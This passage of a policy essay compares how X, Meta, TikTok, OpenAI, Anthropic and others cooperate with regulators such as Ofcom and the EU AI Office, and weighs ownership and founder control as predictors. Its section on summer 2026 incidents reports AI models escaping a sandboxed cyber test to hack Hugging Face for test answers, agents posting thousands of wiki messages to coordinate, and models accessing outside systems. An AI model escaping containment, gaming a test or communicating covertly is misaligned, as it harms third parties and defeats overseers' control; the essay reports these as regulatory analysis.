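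Ofcom (2026) announced on 14 October that it had received the first of these quarterly reports. The company had met its targets for reviewing content, but Ofcom remained concerned about how effectively X took down illegal content, according to Telecompaper's *Ofcom updates on X content monitoring and Grok investigation*.

Both numerical targets measure how quickly X looks at a report, so X could easily meet them by looking at every report within an hour, even if it wrongly left every post online. X could also meet both targets while taking more than four days on average to review 15% of reports, if it reviewed the other 85% in ten hours each. Ofcom will need to check a sample of X's decisions to know whether users are any safer.

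Ofcom's chair, Sir Ian Cheshire, was more positive on 20 October, telling MPs that X "has changed", according to the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026). He had a reason to emphasise progress, since he was also answering criticism that Ofcom was slow and legalistic. But X did accept measurable targets on hate and terror content and report against them.

### The European Commission's two cases

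In December 2025, shortly before the Grok scandal, the European Commission fined X €120 million for breaking the Digital Services Act. The Commission found that X's paid blue checkmarks misled users, that its public archive of advertisements was inadequate, and that it obstructed researchers' access to public data. The last two breaches limited what outsiders could see of the platform. That fits X's record in Australia, where a court penalised it for incomplete answers while it was meeting most governments' removal requests.

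In July 2026 the Commission approved X's plan to remedy its breaches, as MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026) reports. X therefore engaged with the Commission after the fine, though someone would still need to check that it has carried out the plan.

The Commission's investigation of Grok raises the question of how fully X disclosed its risks. The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess the risks of their services every year. X had produced three risk assessment reports, but none covered Grok, according to Vergnolle. One classified the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item" and concluded that X was managing it.

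X may argue that Grok is a separate service run by another company. Vergnolle examined the legal and technical links between Grok and X and concluded that each version of Grok is either part of X or a related system that X should have assessed. The Commission has yet to rule on this. If Vergnolle is right, X filed its reports but left out one of its most serious risks, and a regulator that checked only whether the reports had arrived would have missed the omission.

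Vergnolle also notes that the US administration has put intense pressure on European regulators to enforce the act less strictly, so a lenient outcome would not prove that X had cooperated well. The EU has meanwhile banned AI tools for undressing people, effective December 2026, but Vergnolle doubts that adding rules is better than vigorously enforcing the existing ones.

### Meta, TikTok and X against Ofcom

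So far X seems to fix some problems quickly but resist scrutiny. In 2026 Meta and TikTok joined X in court against the same regulator, over the same kind of demand, so Musk's ownership alone probably doesn't explain the resistance.

In February Ofcom sent each of the three an information notice under section 100 of the Online Safety Act, which lets it demand any information it needs for its online safety work. Ofcom asked for six kinds of information, including user numbers, how many posts each company removed or made less visible, how many users saw harmful content, and how many British users appealed against moderation decisions.

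The companies sought judicial review, a procedure in which a court decides whether a public body has acted lawfully. They raised five grounds between them, though not every company argued all five. Stanciuc (2026), in *Meta, TikTok and X challenge Ofcom over Online Safety Act data demands*, describes their positions at the October hearing:

- X said that no regulator anywhere had ever sent it a more burdensome request for information.
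- Meta objected that Ofcom wanted detailed information about seven of its services without a clearly defined purpose.
- TikTok argued that Ofcom had bypassed a separate monitoring scheme with safeguards of its own.

Ofcom replied that it needed the information to judge whether the new rules were working, and that it had narrowed its request before the notices took effect.

The High Court ruled for Ofcom on 30 October. X had claimed that Ofcom's data request would cost it millions of pounds, according to The Straits Times' *Meta, TikTok, X lose legal challenge against British watchdog* (2026). Law360's *Meta, X, TikTok Lose Fight Over Ofcom Data Demands* reports that the court found the companies had not shown that the burden was disproportionate.

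Administrative Court Blog's *Information notices under the Online Safety Act* (2026) explains two of the other grounds. The first was that Ofcom had exceeded its powers. The act has a separate scheme that requires platforms to produce transparency reports, but these reports cover less than Ofcom's notices did, and the scheme could not take effect until June 2026. The companies said Ofcom was using its general power to get around both limits.

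The judges accepted that a public body can't use a general power to evade the safeguards on a specific one, but held that these two powers had different purposes. Transparency reports exist to inform the public, while Ofcom wanted this information mainly for its own use and might not be allowed to publish it. The judges also took the later start date as a sign that Parliament had not meant to leave Ofcom without section 100 in the meantime. They refused permission to argue this ground because it was "not reasonably arguable".

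TikTok's second argument was that Ofcom had made up its mind in advance. It said Ofcom had wanted an in-house database of information from the main platforms since at least late 2024, and had then looked for a legal justification. The judges asked whether a fair-minded observer would see a real possibility that Ofcom's mind was closed. They accepted that Ofcom may have thought such information desirable before it had the power to demand it. But a public body can lawfully lean towards a decision if it is still willing to change its mind, and Ofcom had consulted before issuing the notices.

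Meta said it was disappointed and still thought gathering information on this scale was disproportionate. TikTok said it was considering the judgment, and X did not immediately respond to Reuters.

### Resistance under other owners

Meta has challenged Ofcom on more issues than X has. Cheshire told MPs that Meta was engaging with Ofcom "despite suing us three times". Besides the information notices, Meta has challenged how Ofcom classifies WhatsApp and calculates fees and potential fines. The case about fees appears to have a stronger legal basis, since a judge gave Meta permission in March to bring it, according to the High Court's *Meta Platforms Inc -v- Ofcom* (2026). If Meta wins, Ofcom would have to change its method, which would also affect the other large platforms, according to The Next Web's *Meta takes Ofcom to the High Court*.

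Meta also gave Ofcom inaccurate information in response to five questions in two formal notices, according to Ofcom's *Investigation into Meta's compliance with statutory requests for information* (2026). Ofcom fined it £450,000 on 9 November, according to Digital Policy Alert. Ofcom issued the notices under an older communications law, so the court case about the Online Safety Act did not affect them. Wrong answers can do more harm than the blanks X left in Australia, because a regulator may rely on a wrong figure for months.

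Companies other than X have also produced poor risk reports. On 3 December the Commission provisionally found that Meta had failed to properly assess and reduce the risk of scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), the risk remained largely unchanged over Meta's first four annual reports. Meta did identify the risk, whereas X's reports left Grok out, but Meta still did not fix the problem.

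TikTok has been just as willing to fight regulators. In February 2026 the Commission provisionally found that TikTok's addictive design broke the Digital Services Act. TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" and promised to contest them by every available means (Stokel-Walker, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*, 2026). In Britain it has spent more than three years contesting a £12.7 million data protection penalty from April 2023, and it lost an appeal on a preliminary issue in August 2026 (Monckton Chambers, *Information Commissioner secures significant victory against TikTok*, 2026).

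Musk owns neither Meta nor TikTok, so his ownership can't be necessary for this kind of resistance. All three companies that received Ofcom's February notices went to court, which suggests that they objected to something about the request itself. It was broad and expensive to answer, and a win would have limited what Ofcom could ask for in future. But the case is weaker evidence than three separate refusals would be, because the companies' decisions were probably not independent. Once one company decides to sue, the others can join at lower cost and with less damage to their reputations.

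The joint case also doesn't show that the three are equally resistant. TikTok answered Australia's 2023 questions about child abuse without any breach, while X fought over them for years. TikTok seems to have been more selective in fighting Ofcom, whereas X resisted both a fairly narrow questionnaire and a very broad one. Musk's ownership may therefore make X quicker to resist, though it does not explain why large platforms go to court.

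## The EU AI Act's first demands on model developers

The notices that Meta, TikTok and X fought in London came under a law about what people see online. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to use similar powers under the EU's AI Act to question companies about AI models themselves. OpenAI and Anthropic have answered its formal questions, but the answers are not public. Much more is known about what the two companies volunteered beforehand, after their models broke into other organisations' systems.

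### Duties and powers

The Act's duties for general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, took effect in August 2025, a year before the Commission could enforce them. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), every developer must document its models for authorities and for businesses that build on them, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of its training content. Developers of the most advanced models must also address risks of large-scale harm, such as cyberattacks or loss of control. Article 55 requires them to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". Act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that the Commission does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing.

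Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, lists the articles that give the Commission its powers:

- Article 91 lets it demand documents and information.
- Article 92 lets it evaluate a model and demand access for that purpose.
- Article 93 lets it order a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.
- Article 101 lets it impose fines, which for a large developer can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

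Before it issues an order under Article 93, the Commission usually holds a structured dialogue with the developer. The developer can offer commitments, which the Commission can then make binding.

Lawyers disagree about how strong these powers are. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told the regulatory news service MLex (2026) that the AI Office cannot restrict models from the European market and that fines are its strongest power. Article 93 contradicts the first claim, and in September the Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. Scannell's more persuasive point is that a restriction might achieve little if the model remains available on the internet.

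### Who signed the Code of Practice

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed all three in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. No major Chinese developer was on the Commission's first list of signatories.

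Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, wrote in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainties for developers and contained measures that went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act". He also shared some European businesses' fear that such rules would hold back advanced AI in Europe. Kaplan had a point about the scope. The Act requires developers to report incidents "without undue delay", while the Code sets deadlines of five days for cybersecurity breaches and 15 days for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. His complaint about uncertainty is less convincing, because a company that rejects the Code still has to work out what "undue delay" means, with less guidance.

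xAI called the copyright provisions "clearly over-reach" and said that other parts of the Code would harm innovation. It accepted the chapter that demands the most safety work, yet a year later the Future of Life Institute's reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team there.

Meta and xAI have the same duties under the Act as other model developers. A signatory can point to the Code to show that it meets these duties, while a company that has not signed must show the Commission that its own methods are adequate. Signing does not create a legal presumption of compliance, so the Commission can still find a signatory in breach. But the Commission takes commitments under the Code into account when it sets fines. It has also said that it will focus on whether signatories follow the Code, and that other companies may receive more requests for information and for access to their models.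 The number of requests a company receives is therefore a poor measure of how well it cooperates.

### The first requests

On 24 August, the AI Office sent requests titled "Simple request for information", though Mätzler found them more complicated than the title suggested. The requests followed two tracks, which Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, described in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

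The Commission sent the safety and security requests to some developers of the most advanced models. It asked how they stop people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release.

The copyright and transparency requests went to companies that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions about copyright. Euractiv reports that more than 30 companies received these requests, while MLex and Cornelißen give "more than 30" as the total for both tracks. Euractiv's version is probably more reliable because it interviewed Virkkunen, but the difference is small if only a few companies build the most advanced models.

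Virkkunen did not name the recipients. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral and OpenAI did not immediately answer when Euractiv asked whether the Commission had contacted them. Virkkunen said some developers had received no request because they had already been talking closely with the Commission for months. Mätzler, whose firm represents model developers, describes supervision before August as very cooperative. For many companies, then, a formal request in August was a sign that they had stayed out of those talks.

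If a company does not answer, the Commission can send a further request, after which the company risks a fine. The public does not know how many companies answered in August and September, how complete their answers were, or whether any missed a deadline. eSafety publishes a summary of each company's answers to its notices, but the Commission has published nothing comparable. The Commission also has limited capacity to check the answers. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reports that 40 of the office's 140 staff work on AI safety, and they have to cover every developer of advanced models.

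### The summer incidents and who reported them

OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test of how well they could carry out cyberattacks. According to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased model, switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity, and confined the models to an environment without internet access. The models escaped through a previously unknown software flaw and hacked Hugging Face to get the answers to the test.

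Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it. OpenAI revealed on 21 July that its own agents had carried out the attack. Faegre Drinker's *AI Briefing* reports that Anthropic began reviewing its own records days later. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing.

OpenAI and Anthropic both seem to have told the Commission about the incidents before they told the public. *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*, an article of uncertain origin, quotes a Commission official as saying so on 31 July. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) also reports that OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident to the AI Office. The dates of these first contacts are not public, so outsiders can't tell whether either company met the Code's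 five-day deadline.

OpenAI had less choice about disclosure than Anthropic did. Hugging Face had already announced the attack, and an investigation might well have traced it to OpenAI. Anthropic found its incidents in its own records, so its disclosure is better evidence of candour. But it searched them only after OpenAI's announcement had made such incidents front-page news.

Two earlier OpenAI incidents became public in September, and outside researchers uncovered both.

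| Incident | How it became public | What the company told the AI Office |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents take over a German-language wiki, spring 2026 | Researchers found it; OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September | Accounts conflict |
| OpenAI agents target RubyGems, a software registry, in May 2026 | Researchers published their findings on 11 September | No formal report by 18 September |
| OpenAI agents hack Hugging Face, July 2026 | Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July; OpenAI admitted its role on 21 July | Reported, apparently before 21 July |
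| Anthropic models access three organisations | Anthropic disclosed it after its own review | Informed the Commission, apparently before going public |

OpenAI's agents wrote roughly 18,000 posts on the wiki over two months to pass messages to one another. Reuters found that OpenAI's leadership had known about this for weeks before the company confirmed it. The Next Web, citing Reuters, reports that OpenAI had filed an incident report about the wiki by 7 September, but Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* says OpenAI did not report it. Both outlets link their accounts to the same warning from the Commission that incident reports are "not just a tick-box". The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026) says only that the Commission had received an incident report from OpenAI. One of the outlets may have misunderstood which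 incident the report was about. Regnier refused to say when the report had arrived, so even if it was about the wiki, it could have come months late.

A Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv that OpenAI had not filed a formal report on the RubyGems incident, though the AI Office knew about it and was in contact with the company. According to the researchers, the agents had tried to exploit a recently discovered security flaw. OpenAI said the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm the researchers' claim.

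Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may be reading the duty to report "serious incidents" narrowly. The Act leaves room for this because it does not make entirely clear how serious an incident must be. Nobody has shown that the agents on the wiki stole anything or did measurable harm. But a narrow reading lets the company decide which warning signs to report to the regulator, and the public learned of these two cases only because outsiders were looking.

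OpenAI has since become more open about such incidents. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* found no information on any OpenAI framework for reporting serious incidents. In mid-September 2026, days after the RubyGems findings, OpenAI announced an internal framework for faster reporting and disclosed more cases of its models behaving unexpectedly.

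### Why the AI Office asked for more

OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave the AI Office documents about the summer incidents. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that the office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests. The office has not publicly explained what was missing, but its later questions give some idea. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a report that the Commission asked both companies how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

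If the Commission still needed to ask something as basic as how many incidents there had been, it either lacked a full list or did not trust the one it had. It had good reason for doubt after researchers uncovered the wiki and RubyGems cases. The Commission's panel of independent scientific advisers was also concerned that many incidents may go unreported, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026).

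OpenAI's first public account of the Hugging Face attack also gave few details. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) contrasts it with Hugging Face's detailed report. OpenAI may have told the Commission more than it told the public, but it evidently did not tell the Commission enough.

OpenAI and Anthropic have both replied to the formal requests. In early December, a Commission spokesperson said the Commission was "currently assessing the replies" (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Bloomberg's sources expect formal investigations to open in December or January. The Commission could open an investigation because of the incidents themselves, so opening one would not prove that the replies were poor.

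The companies may also be worse off for having come forward. Arnold and Llerena warn that while reporting remains almost entirely voluntary, companies that offer information will face more scrutiny than less cooperative ones. A developer that kept a similar incident secret would avoid an investigation if nobody found out.

### Whether the Act covers a test that goes wrong

OpenAI and Anthropic may be able to argue that the Commission has no power to investigate these incidents, because the Act exempts research, testing and development of models before they go on the market. Küsters concludes in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the attack probably falls outside the reporting duty for this reason. Scannell told Euronews that it was "a bit of a stretch" to treat an agent's escape during development as putting it into service.

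European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *After an AI broke into Hugging Face* defends the Commission's position by pointing out that GPT-5.6 Sol was already available in Europe. An exemption for models not yet on the market therefore probably could not cover Sol. But OpenAI has said that the unreleased model was chiefly responsible, and this argument would not help the Commission in a case involving only unreleased models.

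The exemption also does not cover testing in real-world conditions. A Commission official told Euronews that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes its test and affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory. OpenAI would presumably answer that it had planned a contained test and that an accident does not make it a real-world test. The Commission's reading fits the exemption's purpose better, because developers have little need for freedom to experiment on companies that never agreed to take part.

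The Commission also made a broader argument to MLex, that a company's internal use of a model might count as placing it on the market. If the courts agreed, the Act could cover many models that developers keep to themselves, which are often more capable than the ones they sell. This would greatly extend the law, but the Commission has said only that it will assess each incident separately. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green lawmaker who helped negotiate the Act, said this was not enough for legal certainty. He thinks the Act would need updating if the exemption turned out to cover models that escape.

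Because the Act may not cover the incidents, OpenAI and Anthropic may have given the Commission information they could have withheld, which makes their conduct look somewhat better. Neither is known to have refused the Commission's requests on legal grounds, whereas X spent years arguing that it had no duty to answer eSafety. But OpenAI and Anthropic have less reason to fight a request for information than a fine, so they may still bring a legal challenge if the Commission finds a breach.

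### Signatories and their answers so far

OpenAI and Anthropic both signed the whole Code, but the AI Office still found their voluntary disclosures insufficient. So far there is no good evidence on whether companies that signed give better answers, because it is not known whether the Commission sent requests to Meta or xAI, or how they responded if it did. Meta and xAI are also not known to have had similar incidents. They may have had none, or they may not have noticed or disclosed them.

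Signatories also differ from one another. In spring 2026, OpenAI was the first to offer the Commission access to its latest model. Anthropic had met EU officials several times but had made no similar offer, according to Blockport's *EU in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic over model access*. By 10 September, the EU's cybersecurity agency was testing advanced models from both companies. But outsiders had to uncover two of OpenAI's incidents, while Anthropic disclosed its break-ins after its own search.

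Signing the Code could still make a company more willing to talk informally. The August requests went mainly to companies not yet in such talks, and if most of them had not signed, that would be some evidence of this effect. But a company that already meant to cooperate would also be more likely to sign, so the Code might not be the cause.

The copyright requests could be a better test of cooperation than the incidents. More than 30 companies had to answer questions on the same subject, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had signed the Code's copyright chapter, while Meta and xAI had not. Outsiders could compare the companies' responses only if the Commission published which companies it asked and how fully each one answered.

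## Ownership and control as predictors

A predictor is useful only if outsiders can see it before a regulator sends a request. Ownership meets this condition because most large AI companies disclose who elects their directors. It is less clear what ownership predicts, because every kind of owner has some reason to help regulators and some to resist them.

### Why owners could matter either way

A listed company must disclose any fine large enough to matter to its shareholders, who may sell their shares after a scandal, so its managers have a reason to stay on good terms with regulators. But shareholders also judge managers on quarterly results, and cutting safety or legal staff raises profits long before it causes a scandal. In *Corporate governance and pollution externalities of public and private firms*, Shive and Forster (2019) discuss a model by the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales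 that predicts an "amoral drift" in listed firms, because each of thousands of investors feels too little responsibility for the firm's conduct to vote for a good deed that costs money.

A controlling founder can ignore quarterly results and pay for safeguards that other shareholders would call wasteful. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reports that Anthropic planned to give its founders extra votes to help insulate them from outside shareholder pressure. But the same votes would also prevent other shareholders from stopping a founder who fought a regulator needlessly.

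### Evidence from older industries

Shive and Forster matched 2,345 American firms to federal records of their plants for 2007 to 2016. They compared firms in the same industry, state and year, and adjusted for size, debt and the share of assets in plant and equipment. In the broader of two federal datasets, independent private firms emitted about 33% less greenhouse gas than listed firms (a log-emissions coefficient of −0.399). In the dataset covering the largest emitters, they emitted 72% less. Independent private firms also incurred fewer environmental penalties. Private firms backed by investment sponsors, such as private equity funds, did not differ reliably from listed ones.

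These results depend a lot on the adjustments. Before any adjustment, independent private firms emitted more per dollar of revenue than listed firms. Among electric utilities, whose output the researchers could measure directly, the gap halved once they accounted for the generators' age. When they paired each private firm with a listed firm of similar size in the same industry, the difference in enforcement was significant only for cases that went to court.

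Shive and Forster also compared listed firms with one another to look for the cause. Firms whose chief executive also chaired the board did not pollute less, as they should have if concentrated power made leaders feel responsible. Emissions were about 7% lower for each extra board member and about 10% lower for each extra ten percentage points of mutual fund ownership. That looks more like an effect of outside oversight than of concentrated power. It is a bad sign for founder control, though a chief executive who chairs the board is much easier to remove than a founder with most of the votes.

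Government ownership seems to make compliance worse. In *When Governments Regulate Governments*, Konisky and Teodoro compared publicly and privately owned facilities of the same kind. They studied 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals under the US Clean Air Act from 2000 to 2011, and 4,277 water utilities under the US Safe Drinking Water Act from 2010 to 2013.

| Type of violation | Excess among government-owned facilities, relative to the average |
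|---|---|
| Any breach of air pollution rules | 9% |
| Serious breach of air pollution rules | 20% |
| Unsafe or improperly treated drinking water | 14% |
| Failure to test or report on drinking water | 29% |

Government-owned plants and hospitals that broke the air rules were also about 20% less likely to be fined. Konisky and Teodoro argue that a public agency must win political support for the money it needs to comply, while a private firm can often pass the cost on to customers. A fine also works less well on a public agency, because it falls on the people the regulator is meant to protect. But when they widened the air pollution sample to every type of facility, the difference was no longer statistically significant.

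Owners also influence managers through pay. In *The link between executive remuneration incentives and regulatory noncompliance*, Bouwmeester and Matthaei studied fines against 684 listed American firms from 2000 to 2025, mostly comparing each firm with itself in other years. Increasing the share of executive pay that comes as equity by a fifth, for example from 40% to 48%, was associated with 16.5% more fines.

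That example makes the finding look stronger than it is, because equity already made up 84% of pay in the average firm-year, and raising that share by a fifth would take it past 100%. The link was also weaker with a one-year gap between pay and fines, and it disappeared with a two-year gap. It appears to have been negative after the financial crisis. The sample includes only firms with at least one fine, so it can't show whether equity pay leads a law-abiding firm to start breaking rules. Pay probably has some effect, but this is weak evidence for a large one.

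### From pollution to information requests

Answering a regulator's information notice takes staff time and a willingness to admit embarrassing facts, whereas cutting a plant's emissions may take new equipment. Most of the greenhouse gas that Shive and Forster counted was also legal to emit, so their main result concerns voluntary restraint more than compliance with the law. Their penalty figures and the fines in the pay study depend partly on whom regulators choose to pursue.

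The types of owner do not match well either. Many of the independent private energy firms in the pollution study were cooperatives owned by their customers. Private AI developers usually depend on investors who expect to sell at a profit, so they are more like the study's sponsor-backed firms. Shive and Forster give Tesla before its 2010 listing as an example of a sponsor-backed firm. If their results applied to AI at all, we would expect little difference between private and listed developers.

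The drinking water study offers the closest parallel to information requests, because a utility that fails to test its water or report the results leaves its regulator uninformed. The gap between public and private owners was about twice as large for these failures as for unsafe water, relative to the average for each. Konisky and Teodoro think such failures are better evidence of how a utility is managed, since it can have bad water through no fault of its own. Ownership may therefore affect candour more than safety. But no government owns any of the leading American AI developers, so the study can't be used to rank them.

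### Who controls the main AI companies

Anthropic has the most complicated structure. It listed its shares on 19 November 2026, raising a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes two special shares that carry votes but no right to profits. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are meant to have no financial interest in the company, holds one and uses it to elect a majority of the board. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds the other, which carries 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors.

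Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, describes two limits on the founders' share. If most of the seven founders cannot agree, its votes are cast in the same proportions as those of the public's shares. The share lapses after 90 days with fewer than three founders in their joint company. Amazon and Google, two of Anthropic's large backers, hold non-voting shares.

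The trust is less powerful than its board majority suggests. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule it, and that it looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety. Its four current trustees are the head of a health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a physicist.

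A non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls OpenAI. A special share lets the foundation control the board even if it sells its 26% stake (Bracy, *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, 2026). But the foundation has a large financial interest in the company's success. It held about $167 billion in OpenAI equity and share rights at the end of 2025, and made about $41 million in grants that year (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights*, 2026). Outside shareholders may soon matter more. OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock market listing in June 2026 (Wheatley, *OpenAI confidentially files its IPO paperwork*, 2026) and could list in 2027 (Dina, *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*, 2026).

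Founder control is simpler at other companies. Mark Zuckerberg has more than half the votes at Meta with less than 15% of its shares, according to The Information. Larry Page and Sergey Brin have long held a majority of votes at Alphabet, Google's parent. Elon Musk's xAI bought X in 2025, and his rocket company, SpaceX, bought xAI in February 2026. SpaceX listed its shares that June, with extra votes for Musk. Liang Wenfeng leads DeepSeek and co-founded its parent, the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer.

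The table sets these structures beside each company's conduct in the cases so far.

| Company | Who has control | More cooperative conduct | Less cooperative conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Trust elects most directors; founders hold 50.1% of most other votes | Opened internal records to METR | Gave the EU's AI Office too little at first |
| OpenAI | OpenAI Foundation | Offered the EU access to its latest model | Filed no formal report on the RubyGems incident |
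| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | Let METR examine internal models | Gave Ofcom inaccurate answers |
| Google | Larry Page and Sergey Brin | Signed the whole Code of Practice | Answered eSafety incompletely |
| xAI and X | Elon Musk | Agreed to testing by CAISI | Fought an eSafety notice for years |
| Microsoft | No controlling shareholder | Gave eSafety unflattering figures | None in these cases |
| DeepSeek | High-Flyer and Liang Wenfeng | Publishes its models for anyone to test | Ignored the Future of Life Institute's survey |

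### Founder control in the cases

Google and X both have controlling founders or owners, but when eSafety found their answers incomplete, Google supplied several of the missing answers and accepted a warning, while X went to court. Companies without a controlling founder differ just as much. Microsoft told eSafety about slow response times, but Apple left out its safety staffing figures. So founder control alone can't explain who cooperates.

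Anthropic is a poor example of a cooperative company under founder control, because its founders received their special share only when the company listed. By then it had already worked with government testers for two years and let METR into its offices. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post by a pseudonymous blogger, describes the earlier arrangement. Ordinary shareholders elected two of the seven directors (both founders), investors elected one, and the trust elected four. One of the trust's seats was vacant in October, so its directors held three of the six filled seats, and Dario Amodei, as chief executive, could break a tie.

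Anthropic's listing allows a before-and-after comparison. If the company gives evaluators less access in 2027, the new shareholders or the founders' new votes might be responsible, but it will be hard to tell which mattered because both arrived on the same day. Twitter's change of owner is hard to interpret for the same reason, since Musk took the company private and dismissed most of its staff within months.

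Formal voting power can also be a poor indicator of who makes a company's decisions. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) recalls that OpenAI's board used its formal power to dismiss Sam Altman on 17 November 2023. Employees revolted, investors applied pressure, and Altman returned four days later, while most of the directors who had removed him left. A regulator that had studied only OpenAI's charter would have misjudged who could commit the company to anything. At Alphabet, Page and Brin may have less influence than the votes they still hold suggest, because they gave up their executive posts in 2019, whereas Zuckerberg and Musk run their companies themselves.

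Meta and X have fought regulators harder than Google has, which might mean that founder control matters mainly when the founder also runs the company. Two companies are too few to establish this, and TikTok has fought nearly as hard.

A controlling founder also bears little of the cost of a fine. Zuckerberg owns under 15% of Meta's shares, so he bears less than 15 cents of every dollar the company pays. Other shareholders bear the rest but cannot outvote him. Anthropic's seven founders together own roughly a tenth of the company. They have promised to give away 80% of their equity, which would reduce both their share of any fine and their gain from cutting corners, so the overall effect on their incentives could go either way.

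### Does founder control make companies more extreme?

Founder control could still matter by widening the differences between companies. On this view, ordinary shareholders and independent directors pull most companies towards similar, cautious behaviour, while a founder whom nobody can overrule is free to be unusually helpful or hostile. The average founder-controlled company might then cooperate about as much as others, even if founder control had large effects in individual cases.

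If that were right, founder-controlled companies should vary more in how far they cooperate with regulators than other companies do. The White House scorecard doesn't show this pattern, since neither the highest scorer, OpenAI, nor the lowest, Apple, was founder-controlled. However, few of the signers were, and the scores measure what companies published more than how they treat regulators.

The Ofcom case also counts against the reply, since Zuckerberg's Meta and Musk's X both went to court over the same notices. X's long court fight over Australia's narrower questionnaire fits the reply better, because it is hard to imagine independent directors insisting on it.

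More data of this kind would not settle the matter soon. With five founder-controlled companies and five others, a standard test could rule out chance at the 5% level only if the founder-controlled companies' scores had about three times the standard deviation of the others'.

The reply also cannot predict cooperation on its own, because it allows founder control to make a company either very cooperative or very uncooperative. To forecast how a particular company will respond, a regulator would need to know, before making a request, what the founder thinks of regulation and whether founders act on such views when doing so is expensive.

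## Leaders' ideology as a predictor

A hired chief executive's beliefs, like a founder's, could affect how a company treats regulators, because hired executives often have plenty of freedom to act on them. Management researchers have tested whether executives' politics correlate with rule-breaking, but their results conflict.

### How researchers measure executives' beliefs

Much of this research rests on upper echelons theory, the idea that executives interpret situations through their own values and experience, so a company's choices partly reflect who runs it. Executives' values should matter most where they have discretion. For example, a chief executive has much more discretion in answering a broad question about safety than in responding to a court order to block one post.

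The evidence is mixed on whether leaders' ideology and personality matter more when they have more discretion. *Blue versus Red*, which covers 2,424 listed American firms from 2001 to 2018, found that firms with Democratic-leaning executives scored higher on a measure of integrity in their culture. The gap was smaller where managers were less entrenched, as the theory predicts. But *CEO personality and ideological corporate political activity*, which covers 329 large firms, found that discretion altered the effects of extraversion and openness in opposite directions, so it doesn't simply amplify a leader's traits.

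Few chief executives will fill in a questionnaire about their politics, so researchers use public records of their donations. Juliana Chan, writing for Singapore Management University, describes a scale that runs from −1 for company directors who gave only to Democrats to +1 for those who gave only to Republicans. On a simple scale of this kind, someone who gave $9,000 to Republicans and $1,000 to Democrats would score +0.8, the $8,000 difference divided by the $10,000 total. The sign shows which party the person favors, and the distance from zero shows how strongly.

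A chief executive's politics can also spread to colleagues. *Selection or socialization* (2025), a study of 823 firms, found that other executives' political donations became more like those of a partisan chief executive, but only after they had worked together for several years. Partisan chief executives were no more likely to appoint people who shared their politics. A new leader may therefore need years to change a company's outlook, unless they dismiss much of the staff, as Musk did at Twitter.

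### Strong partisans and misconduct

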